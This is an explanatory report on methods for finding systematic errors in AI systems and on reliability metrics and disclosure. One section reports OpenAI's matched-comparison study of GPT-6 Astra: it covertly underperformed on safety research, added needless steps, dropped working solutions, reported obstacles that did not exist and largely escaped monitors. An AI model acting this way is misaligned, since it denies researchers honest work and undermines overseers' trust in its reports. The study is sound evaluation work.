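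EvalTree first has a language model describe the skill that each question requires. It then groups similar skills and repeatedly divides the groups into smaller ones, forming a tree with the whole benchmark at the top and single questions at the bottom. At each branch, it tests whether the model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a branch as a weakness only if accuracy is also significantly below the threshold on every sufficiently large branch directly under it. For a model that does well on basic arithmetic but badly on abstract algebra, it would report "abstract algebra" as the weakness, not "algebra".

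EvalTree runs many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so some reported weaknesses could be chance results. Zeng and colleagues leave users to account for this when choosing the threshold. They also checked the weaknesses on held-out questions, and accuracy was generally below the threshold there too. Extra training data aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree found in Llama 3.1 8B raised its MATH accuracy 2.5 times as much as extra data on mathematics in general.

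An apparent weakness can come from how responses are scored. In votes from Chatbot Arena, EvalTree found a branch about ethical and inclusive communication on which two small models, Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4. Many of the requests in that branch were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

EvalTree sorts questions, but a model can fail the same question in several ways. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) sort the mistakes themselves in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*. They collected about 7,000 wrong answers by 83 models on 35 datasets. A language model compared each wrong answer with the reference answer or with other models' correct answers, and identified the first major mistake. It then grouped the mistakes into 17 types. The most common was faulty logical reasoning, followed by leaving out something the question required.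 On three benchmarks known for difficult reasoning, about 44% of errors had little to do with reasoning. These were often mistakes in calculation or counting, or incomplete answers.

These figures are shares of errors, not error rates, so they can mislead a developer who compares two models. If one model makes 60 reasoning errors and 40 calculation errors, and a better one makes 15 reasoning errors and 20 calculation errors, the share of calculation errors rises from 40% to 57% even though their number halves.

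The labels may also be less reliable than they look. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues had another language model choose between the assigned label and a random alternative, and it chose the assigned label 92% of the time. This test is easy, because guessing would score 50% and a random alternative will often be obviously wrong, and it doesn't show whether the assigned label was the best of the 17.

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) shows how much a system's apparent main failure can depend on the order in which a classifier checks its categories. The study initially tried to classify the failures of twelve models in eleven languages, and a category called "Collapse" seemed to be the main failure everywhere. But more than one category applied to 50.1% of failures, and the classifier checked the categories in a fixed order and assigned only one. Swapping two of the checks changed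 the most common category for eleven of the twelve models. Across all the orders that made a difference, Collapse's share of failures varied by fifty percentage points.

A simple example can produce a swing that large. Suppose that out of 100 failures, 50 fit both categories A and B, 25 fit only A and 25 fit only B. A classifier that checks A first reports 75 failures of type A, and one that checks B first reports 25. ErrorMap instead labels each failure by the first major mistake in the answer, so its results may be more stable. But because each failure gets only one label, a reader can't tell from the shares how many failures had several causes.

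### Changing one feature and keeping the task the same

Groups often differ in more than one way. If a system makes more errors on questions in Spanish than in English, the Spanish questions may be harder. A matched comparison avoids this problem by giving the system two versions of each task that differ only in the feature of interest. The protein-design prompts that differed only in their target are an example.

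Matching also makes better use of the data. Suppose a system answers 200 questions in two versions, with these results:

| | Version B right | Version B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Version A right** | 150 | 25 |
| **Version A wrong** | 5 | 20 |

The system is right on 87.5% of the A versions and 77.5% of the B versions. In 170 pairs the result is the same on both versions, so the difference comes entirely from the other 30. If the feature had no effect, those 30 should split about evenly, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 is about one in 3,000. If the same two percentages had come from separate sets of 200 unrelated questions, the chance of a difference at least this large would be about one in 120.

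OpenAI used a matched comparison to investigate its GPT-6 Astra model. Researchers at the company had noticed that Astra added unnecessary steps to safety research, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. In one case, a project to evaluate sabotage by models made no progress for days, then moved quickly after the researcher switched to another model. OpenAI published its findings in November 2026 as "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks", which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026).

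According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, the testers gave Astra coding tasks in two versions that differed only in the names of variables and functions, the comments and the documentation. One version looked like research on AI safety and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking list in the safety version and about 16% in the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap, so the safety version probably wasn't harder to understand.

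If the testers had used only the safety version, a score of 10% would have looked like the result of difficult tasks. Reading the model's written reasoning didn't reveal much of the problem either. IT之家 gives the size of the gap after OpenAI removed various runs:

| Runs included | Gap in completed items |
|---|---|
| All | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without stated decisions to withhold help | 4.7 points |
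| Also without any expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

Most of the gap therefore came from runs in which Astra neither refused nor stated a decision to do less. In most of the sessions that first worried the researchers, OpenAI's monitors hadn't flagged the behaviour as misalignment.

The last row suggests that ethical doubt is related to the weaker performance, but it doesn't prove that doubt was the cause. When testers remove runs because of what the model wrote, the remaining runs on the two sides are no longer properly matched. OpenAI also found that an instruction to be careful widened the gap by 50%. It considers excessive caution the simplest explanation and found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI couldn't identify the exact cause.

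A model may have good reasons to refuse some of this work, such as training another model to evade monitoring. OpenAI objects to Astra appearing to carry on with the task, because a researcher could then wrongly conclude that a method didn't work.

OpenAI also looked at its employees' everyday use, where Astra's reasoning contained a decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. This comparison is weaker evidence that the framing matters, because the two groups of requests weren't matched and probably differed in content.

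### What each method can't find

Each method depends on something that the tester may not have:

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting by a known feature | Right answers and a record of the feature | Slices that nobody recorded |
| Slice discovery | Right answers and an embedding that represents the feature | Features that the embedding leaves out, and slices with very few cases |
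| Weakness profiling | Right answers or ratings, and a language model to sort the questions or errors | Skills that the benchmark doesn't test |
| Matched comparison | A suspected feature that the tester can change on its own, and a score or a rule that the answer should stay the same | Errors that occur in both versions, and features that nobody suspects |

Methods that rely on reference answers are also affected by any mistakes in those answers. For example, if the clerks who had quarrelled with one supplier also provided the answers for the test set, the invoice checker would get a perfect score on that supplier's invoices by holding all of them. Neither splitting the test by supplier nor slice discovery would reveal the error, because both would count the wrong verdicts as right.

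Wrong labels can also make correct predictions look like errors. When Yu and colleagues listed the photos on which their model had done worst among people labeled as not blond, some of those people had blond hair, so the model had been right about them.

A matched comparison can sometimes reveal an error that is also in the labels. The company could take a valid invoice, replace only the supplier's name and details with those of another approved supplier, and see whether the verdict changes. It doesn't need to know the right verdict, only that the supplier's identity shouldn't affect it. But somebody has to think of changing the supplier. And if the clerks had quarrelled with both suppliers, the checker would hold both versions and the comparison wouldn't reveal the error.

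## What current reliability metrics show and hide

Anyone who buys or deploys a system usually sees summary scores and not a list of the inputs it fails on. The most detailed attempt to score reliability concerns agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web or changing a booking. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into twelve metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

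| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action types | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Action order | Whether runs take the actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and computation vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
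| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats change, relative to normal accuracy |
| | Prompt | Accuracy when instructions are reworded, relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the share of tasks solved |
| | Discrimination | AUROC of the stated confidence |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
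| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall reliability score as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because averaging it in could hide a rare catastrophe.

The *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public website, reports test results for 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tests used GAIA, a benchmark whose 165 questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times.

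### Failing every time counts as consistent

Outcome consistency starts from p̂, the share of an agent's runs on a task that succeed. The task's score is

(2p̂ − 1)²,

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task that the agent fails on every run scores 1, the same as a task it solves on every run. A task with an even split scores 0.

The preprint of February 2026 used a different formula. It divided the variance of the five results by p̂(1 − p̂), the variance expected at that success rate, and subtracted the ratio from 1. But the researchers calculated the first variance with a correction for small samples, which multiplies it by K/(K − 1) for K runs. With five runs, the ratio was therefore 1.25 for every task with mixed results, and the score was −0.25, which the software raised to 0. Four readers noticed the mistake independently, according to the tracker, and the published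 version corrects it:

| Successful runs out of 5 | February formula | Published formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

The February metric was therefore just the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. In *New Paper*, an essay about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency ranging from 30% to 75%. Those figures aren't comparable with the current ones.

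The published formula is an improvement, but with only five runs it overstates consistency. If an agent's true chance of solving a task is p, its average score on that task is (2p − 1)² plus four times the variance of p̂, which is p(1 − p)/5. This simplifies to

0.8 × (2p − 1)² + 0.2.

An agent that solves tasks by the toss of a coin would therefore average 0.2 and not 0. More runs would reduce this effect.

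### Two agents that are 80% accurate

Suppose agent A always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 20, while agent B has an 80% chance of solving any task on any run. Two other common measures help to compare them. Pass@5 is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in five attempts, and pass^5 is the share that it solves on all five. B's figures are expected values:

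| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| Pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency, February formula | 1 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency, published formula | 1 | 0.49 |

Repeated runs show a clear difference between these agents that accuracy alone can't. If someone can check the results and retry failed tasks, B is the better choice, because it will eventually solve almost everything. If the first attempt is final, each agent fails 20 tasks in 100 on average, and the choice depends on whether someone can keep A away from the tasks it fails.

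Rabanser and colleagues prefer an agent like A. If an agent fails on "a fixed, identifiable subset of tasks", developers can debug those tasks and put safeguards around them, which they can't do if it fails on different tasks each time. The first invoice checker had this advantage over the second. But "fixed" and "identifiable" are separate properties, and outcome consistency measures only the first. Agent A would score 1 whether all 20 failures were requests to change a group booking or had nothing in common.

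The metric doesn't show how many tasks an agent always fails, either. The most accurate agent on GAIA solves 79.2% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.84, according to the tracker's *Benchmark* page. Each task with mixed results lowers the sum of the tasks' consistency scores by 0.64 to 0.96, so 17% to 25% of the tasks had mixed results. If most of those were near misses, with four successes in five runs, the agent failed up to about 26 of the 165 tasks every time. If most were near failures, with one success in five, it may have failed only one or two tasks every time. The two cases call for different remedies but produce the same accuracy and consistency score.

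Five failures in a row are also weak evidence that an agent will always fail. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task fails all five runs 33% of the time.

The outcome consistency metric uses only success and failure, although the tracker describes it as measuring whether the agent returns the same final response. An agent that should refund $100 but refunds $40, $70, $120, $150 and $300 on five runs gets a perfect score because every run fails. An agent that always refunds $40 gets the same score. Telling the two apart requires a metric that compares the wrong answers, such as the collision index.

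### Can the agent flag its own failures?

The predictability metrics come closer to testing whether failures are identifiable. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Suppose agent A, with its 80 fixed successes and 20 fixed failures, reports its confidence in one of three ways:

| Stated confidence | Calibration | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
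| 80% on every task | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 95% on 76 successes and 4 failures, 20% on the rest | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 100% on every success, 95% on every failure | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The first version is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone find the failures. With the second, a person who checks the 20 low-confidence tasks will catch 16 of the 20 failures. The third is badly overconfident, but a rule that sends every task with confidence below 100% to a person would catch all the failures and send no successful tasks for review. The AUROC of 1 indicates that such a rule exists, but someone would have to find it using tasks with known outcomes.

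Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. AUROC has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. The agents' AUROCs on GAIA range from 0.57 to 0.80, and the most accurate agent has the lowest, which is little better than guessing.

On τ-bench, accepting only the answers with the highest confidence barely improves accuracy for most models. The exceptions are Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, and even their improvement is modest. The numbers for individual agents are rough because there are only 26 tasks. For example, the *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than guessing, but the model solved only about five tasks per run.

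A review on PREreview, a site that publishes reviews of preprints, criticises Rabanser and colleagues for relying on models' self-reported confidence, which can change with the wording of the question. They reply in the published version that ordinary users of commercial models can't see the models' internal activity and can only ask. That is a good reason to measure self-reported confidence, but a low AUROC then shows only that the agent doesn't report its likely failures. A separate check may still detect them.

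Failures that a model repeats may also be harder to detect. Every detection method that Tan and colleagues tried did worse on repeated errors than on errors that varied. They used short factual questions, so the result may not apply to agents, but it is a reason not to assume that a more consistent agent's failures are easier to identify.

### Bias inside a squared error

The tracker uses only the Brier score to measure overall predictability. The score is based on mean squared error, which combines bias and variance in one number, so it can hide a bias that would be easy to correct.

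Suppose two AI graders and a group of experts rate the empathy of a mental health chatbot's replies on the same scale. The first grader always rates 0.6 points higher than the experts. The second is 0.6 points too high on half the replies and 0.6 too low on the other half, with no pattern. Both have a mean squared error of 0.36. Subtracting 0.6 from every rating would make the first grader match the experts, but no constant correction would help the second. Reporting the average signed error would show this difference, since it is +0.6 for the first grader and 0 for the second.

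The average signed error can mislead too. If another grader scores replies to teenagers 0.6 too high and an equal number of replies to adults 0.6 too low, its average signed error is also 0. Its errors can be corrected, but only by someone who calculates the bias for each age group.

Of the three versions of agent A, the Brier score ranks the third last, below the version that assigns 80% confidence every time, although the third is the only one whose confidence scores can identify every failure. Most of the third version's penalty comes from overconfidence that a simple rule would fix.

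The tracker's results for GAIA show a similar pattern. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest and least accurate model, solves 12.9% of the tasks. Its Brier score is 0.49, compared with 0.80 for the most accurate agent. Claude 3 Haiku's confidence scores are far too high, but they separate successes from failures better than the other agent's, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.57.

Accuracy explains much of the difference between the Brier scores. An agent that always claims 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so it appears to become more predictable whenever it solves more tasks. The most accurate agent, which solved 79.2% of tasks, scored 0.80. It would have scored 0.84 if it had stated 79.2% confidence on every task.

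### Has reliability stalled?

The main finding of Rabanser and colleagues is that two years of rapid progress in accuracy have brought only small gains in reliability. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the tracker's accuracy figures range from 16.7% to 80.0%, and its overall reliability figures range from 0.69 to 0.87. Accuracy jumped again with the newer models added to the final version, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. According to the tracker's *Key Findings* page, smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones.

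The metrics' design explains some of this. All 15 agents score between 0.84 and 0.99 on robustness, so a third of the overall score hardly varies. Weak models can also score well on outcome consistency by failing the same tasks on every run. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.84 and GPT-5.5 scores 0.60, but Claude 3 Haiku's figures imply that it failed at least about 110 of the 165 tasks on all five runs. GPT-5.5 solves 62.8% of the tasks, according to its *Agent* page, and many of its mixed results are probably on tasks that the older model could never do.

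Consistency falls as a model goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, then rises as the model approaches solving it every time. So consistency can stay flat over several generations of models even if each generation is more useful than the last. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. They also note that low accuracy probably explains why some models are more consistent on harder tasks. Low accuracy could also explain why smaller models are more consistent. Pass^5 would help to test this because consistent failure does not raise the score.

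The metrics are therefore less independent of accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues intended. The PREreview reviewer asked for an analysis of how the twelve metrics correlate, which would help show how much each one adds. Because of the equal weights, outcome consistency makes up one ninth of the overall score, so the entire difference between agents A and B in the earlier example changes that score by less than 0.06.

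Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their essay that their choice of metrics is partly subjective, though they fixed the list before running the experiments. They note that agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years if the trend continued in a straight line, but they don't expect this because they think going from 90% to 99% will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. The evidence that agents remain inconsistent on tasks they can solve seems solid. The claim that reliability is improving much more slowly than accuracy is weaker, because the two scales aren't comparable and failure can raise a reliability score.

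### The missing information about tasks

None of the twelve formulas includes what a task is about. Rabanser and colleagues split GAIA by its three levels of difficulty and found that confidence becomes a slightly worse guide on harder tasks. But a customer can't easily tell whether a new request is hard. Rabanser and colleagues left for future work a classification that would separate errors a retry can fix from persistent blind spots.

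Two of the metrics start from data that could reveal more. For prompt robustness, the researchers had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways, imitating the typos and abbreviations of real users, and divided the accuracy on the reworded tasks by the original accuracy. This is a matched comparison, but the ratio discards the pairing. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks in their original wording, and rewording makes it fail 15 of those and solve 15 others. Its accuracy is still 80%, so its prompt robustness is a perfect 1, even though the wording changed the outcome of 30 tasks. If the 15 new failures all contain abbreviated dates, the developers have a systematic error to fix. (They would first have to check how many outcomes change when the wording stays the same.)

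The safety results are more informative because the researchers sorted violations by the rule that the agent broke. On τ-bench, the most common kind was getting an amount wrong, such as a charge or a refund. A company could respond by having a person or a simple program check every payment. The overall safety score hides this again, since it is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

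An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity (1) in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks. A language model assigns the severities, and the PREreview reviewer points out that nobody has properly established how reliable its ratings are.

Mistakes in a benchmark can look like systematic errors by the agent. Earlier research had found flaws, including wrong reference answers, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. If a task's reference answer is wrong, an agent that handles the task correctly on all five runs gets five failures and a perfect consistency score for that task. If the agent is also confident, it looks overconfident. Removing the flawed tasks improved predictability for almost every agent but didn't reliably improve consistency.

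In GAIA, some agents could find the right answers in a file or on websites that host the benchmark, so an audit blocked access to those answers before the final results. An agent that looks up the benchmark's answer can solve a task every time in the test and still fail on the same kind of task in use.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a review published in September 2026, proposes a broader set of measurements. For systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory, it adds recoverability (returning to a good state after something goes wrong) and governability (keeping the system under control). It also recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task, because a correct final result can follow an unsafe step. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes the right booking without checking the caller's identity.

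The review's most relevant proposal for systematic errors concerns the tests themselves. Rankings of agents can change with the choice of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge. It suggests splitting the variation in scores into components, to check whether an apparent difference between agents is really an interaction between agents and tasks. Suppose agent X solves 90% of refund tasks and 50% of booking changes, while agent Y solves 60% and 80%:

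| Share of refund tasks in the test | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 66% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 30% | 62% | 74% |

Either agent can score higher overall, depending on the mix of tasks. Knowing the interaction is useful because a company could send refunds to X and booking changes to Y, and solve 85% of an evenly mixed workload. But analysing results by kind of task is possible only if someone has labelled the tasks.

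### Crash rates for driverless cars

Crash statistics for driverless cars have the same limits as an agent's accuracy. Suppose a robotaxi company finds that its cars have 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than comparable human drivers. Several of the cars then drive into a construction closure on a freeway. Nobody is hurt, but the state bars the company's cars from freeways.

The 80% figure compares average rates of injury crashes. It is evidence that the cars cause less injury overall than human drivers would over similar miles, but it doesn't show how the cars behave in a particular situation, such as a closure. The closure incident doesn't affect the figure because an incident without injuries doesn't count as an injury crash. Even if closures did cause some injuries, they could barely change the average, because they account for a small share of all miles.

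The incident doesn't show how often the cars fail at closures, because that would require knowing how many closures they handled correctly. Several cars made the same mistake in one place, which is like an agent failing one task on several runs. This suggests that the error is repeatable there, but it doesn't show how many other closures would cause it. Construction is an ordinary part of freeway driving, so the error probably occurred under normal operating conditions, unless something about this closure was unusual.

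The state's ban is like sending all handwritten invoices to a clerk, except that it covers every freeway mile, not only the closures. Whether it makes people safer depends on how the cars compare with human drivers on freeways, including at closures. An average over all roads doesn't show that comparison.

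## What a reliability report should disclose

A reliability report should give each agent's results for each kind of task. A company that wants to send refunds to one agent and booking changes to another needs those results and can't get them from an average. The phrase "99% reliable" on its own doesn't define failure, describe the conditions of use, or give evidence that still holds under those conditions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* requires all three for any claim about reliability.

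### The items and who proposed them

Researchers and companies have proposed many of the items a reliability report needs. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the model card, a short document that accompanies a model and gives its results for different groups of people. *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) advised the US standards agency NIST on how to test agents. In November 2026, Anthropic published advice on building safety tests, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The items marked "inference" in the table follow from how systematic errors behave rather than from these proposals.

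| Item | What it lets a user do | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of failure and conditions tested | Check whether their own use is similar | *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* |
| Results of repeated runs | See whether a success was luck | Rabanser and colleagues |
| Separate counts of repeatable and random failures | Choose between retrying a task and giving it to someone else | Inference |
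| Error rates by slice, with sample sizes and intervals | Keep the system away from inputs it handles badly | Mitchell and colleagues |
| Errors in each direction | Prepare for false alarms or for misses | Mitchell and colleagues |
| Severity of errors | Weigh rare disasters against common nuisances | Rabanser and colleagues |
| Operating point | Know which mix of errors the supplier chose | Mitchell and colleagues |
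| Costs behind the operating point, and who bears them | Judge whether the same choice suits them | Inference |
| Abstention rate, and results when forced to answer | Estimate how much work remains for people | Inference |
| Errors shared with other models or judges | Decide whether a second model is worth buying | Inference |
| Failures that the tests could not have found | Avoid treating untested cases as safe | Inference |
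| Version tested, and what would make the results out of date | Know when to ask for new results | *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* |

When a developer tests a system with repeated runs, it should publish the share of tasks that failed on every run, and how often the wrong answers to those tasks matched. Both figures are needed because a system can fail every time while giving different answers. According to Rabanser and colleagues, New York City's chatbot gave ten journalists different answers to the same question in 2024, all of them incorrect, so asking again wouldn't have helped. They also describe an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts, so a customer who is refused can get the refund by asking again.

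A developer reporting the direction of errors has to define what counts as a positive. In a reply quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that very low false negatives in the company's biology filters mean "significant false positives", where a false positive is a harmless request that the filter blocks. But Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on one of Anthropic's models, uses "false negatives" for needless refusals. Either usage is fine if the writer explains it, but a reader who confuses them will get the direction of the errors backwards.

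Amodei's reply also describes an operating point without giving error rates. It includes the direction of the errors and the reason for accepting them, which is the danger of bioweapons, but a biologist can't tell from it whether the filter will block one request in twenty or nine in ten.

Severity matters because damage can grow even as the error rate falls. Mowshowitz points out that people will give a more capable model more important tasks and supervise it less, so its rarer mistakes can do more harm. If the error rate halves from 2% to 1% while the average damage per error rises from $100 to $500, the expected loss per task goes up from $2 to $5.

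*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* counts abstention as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. This is sensible for a single case, but by this rule a system that passed every case to a person would be perfectly reliable. A report should therefore disclose the abstention rate, which shows how much work goes back to people, and the results of a test with abstention switched off, which show how much of that work was necessary.

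Shared errors matter most to a buyer who plans to use one system to check another. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. When a language model graded the test, the developer should also say which model, how often it agreed with human experts and in which direction it erred. Anthropic also advises checking AI graders against experts.

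The number of cases in a test limits how rare a failure it is likely to find. Rabanser and colleagues think that agents working without supervision in critical infrastructure will probably need to succeed 99.9% to 99.999% of the time. Supporting a claim of 99.9% with 95% confidence requires about 3,000 independent cases without a failure, and 99.999% requires about 300,000. A test of 165 tasks can't support either claim, even if the agent solves all of them.

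### A specimen report

Suppose a supplier sells hospitals a triage classifier. It reads each arriving patient's age, vital signs and the nurse's note, then marks the patient "urgent" or "can wait", or refers the case to a senior nurse. The supplier's brochure gives an accuracy of 90.5%. A fuller report on the same test could look like this, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
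| Version | 2.1. New results needed if the model, the threshold or the format of the notes changes |
| Failure | A verdict that differs from that of two doctors who later read the full record. "Urgent" means the patient needed a doctor within 30 minutes |
| Conditions | 10,000 consecutive adults who walked into three city emergency departments, with notes in English |
| Referred to a nurse | 500 patients (5%), of whom 100 were urgent. When forced to answer, the classifier was wrong on 175 of the 500 |
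| Misses | 45 of the other 900 urgent patients: 5.0% (3.8–6.6%) |
| False alarms | 860 of the other 8,600 non-urgent patients: 10.0% (9.4–10.7%) |
| Same error in all five runs | 36 of the 45 misses and 602 of the 860 false alarms |
| Slices tested | 40, all chosen before the test |
| Worst slice | Over 75: 18 of 120 urgent patients missed, or 15.0% (9.7–22.5%). Everyone else: 27 of 780, or 3.5% (2.4–5.0%) |
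| Pattern confirmed on new patients | Over 75, newly confused and without a fever: 21 of 60 urgent patients missed, or 35% (24–48%) |
| Slice with little evidence | Patients who needed an interpreter: 0 of 20 urgent patients missed (0–16%) |
| Severity of misses | Likely harm from the delay, as rated by doctors: minor in 30 cases, serious in 13, life-threatening in 2 |
| Operating point | "Urgent" if the estimated risk is above 5%. The hospitals' managers counted a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, without consulting patients |
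| Shared errors | Another supplier's model missed 27 of the same 45 patients. Nurses with the same information marked 31 of the 45 as urgent |
| What the test could not find | Urgent conditions that no doctor recorded, errors on children or ambulance arrivals, and problems in groups that the records don't identify |

The 90.5% accuracy figure is correct, because the classifier answered 9,500 cases and got 8,595 right. If it had referred none of the 10,000 cases, it would have been right on 89.2% of them. But about half of its alarms are false, which a nurse who knew only the accuracy figure would probably not expect.

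The other entries help a hospital choose a safeguard. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs could correct at most nine of the 45 misses, because the classifier made the other 36 on every run. Adding the second supplier's model could catch at most 18. Suppose 12 of the misses involved confused patients over 75 without a fever, and the classifier gave an answer for 110 such patients in total. Sending all 110 to a nurse would increase referrals from 500 to 610 and could prevent more than a quarter of the misses.

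The classifier missed no cases in the interpreter slice, the best result of any slice, but the data are compatible with a miss rate of up to 16%, which is higher than the rate observed for patients over 75. A hospital with many patients who need an interpreter should collect more cases from this group before it relies on the classifier for them.

Nurses using the same information correctly marked as urgent 31 of the patients the classifier missed, so those errors could in principle be avoided. For the other 14, the information available on arrival may not be enough. Because this comparison covers only the classifier's misses, a hospital deciding whether nurses or the classifier should do triage would also need to know which urgent patients the nurses missed and the classifier caught.

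Some of these disclosures take more work than a single accuracy figure. The supplier had to run the test five times, pay doctors to rate the harm, and find 60 new patients to confirm one pattern. But the slice results, the two error rates and the referral count come from data the supplier already needed to calculate the 90.5%.

### What developers publish now

The model card, proposed in 2019, already resembled parts of the specimen. Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to describe the intended use, break down results by group and by combinations of groups, give the decision threshold, and explain how they estimated uncertainty. One of their example cards, for a model that detects smiles in photos, reported false positive and false negative rates by age and gender.

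Developers often leave out information about how their models fail. In *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), Liang and colleagues examined model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often left the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact empty.

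Leading laboratories now publish much longer documents, called system cards, with their main models. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, has separate sections on alignment, hacking ability, general capabilities and people's impressions of the model. These sections suit a reader who wants to know whether a model is dangerous. A hospital or an airline would also want results for each kind of input it handles, and would probably have to produce many of those itself.

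Following Anthropic's November advice would make such documents more like the specimen. According to Ryan, the company recommends reporting statistical uncertainty, documenting the test settings so that others can reproduce the results, and measuring both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. It gives the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide, which would score well on a test that counts refusals but would fail people in a crisis. The company also recommends testing long conversations, because a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth.

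Companies sometimes publish detailed accounts of systematic errors, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's weak work on safety research. But that account came from a separate investigation, which began because researchers noticed something odd. Routine reliability reports should include the kind of matched comparisons used in that investigation, even when no one has noticed a problem.

### What official rules require

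The triage classifier would count as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act, which lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" among high-risk uses. Article 15 requires the instructions for use to state "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics". Article 13 requires them to also include "any known and foreseeable circumstances that may have an impact" on the expected accuracy and, when appropriate, the system's "performance regarding specific persons or groups of persons".

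These articles would oblige the supplier to disclose the problem with confused older patients once it knew about it. They don't mention sample sizes, intervals, repeated runs or how a threshold weighs different kinds of error. A duty to disclose known weaknesses also gives a supplier some reason not to look for them. Other parts of the Act reduce this incentive, since Article 9 requires suppliers to identify foreseeable risks and Article 10 requires them to examine their data for possible biases.

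Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for uses on the Act's own list, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as many medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A buyer in late 2026 therefore shouldn't assume that a supplier already has to provide such instructions.

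The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers report results for relevant subgroups, with confidence intervals, and includes a sample model card. FDA guidance is not binding, so manufacturers can satisfy the law in other ways.

One audit suggests that public documents have fallen far short of this. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, read the public summaries of 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. About 47% didn't give the study design, 53% didn't give the size of the training sample, and 95.5% gave no demographic information. The FDA may have received more than the summaries contain, and all of these devices predate the 2025 draft. Still, a hospital relying on the summaries could not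 have compared error rates between patient groups for most of the devices.

Voluntary standards mostly describe how to assess a system. ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, guides organisations in assessing how an AI system may affect people and society. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, NIST's 2026 TEVV-Athlon draft has four stages: setting objectives, building tests for the particular context, applying the measurements, and questioning the resulting evidence. A supplier that worked through those stages carefully might well discover the problem with older patients, but it would still have to decide whether to tell its customers.

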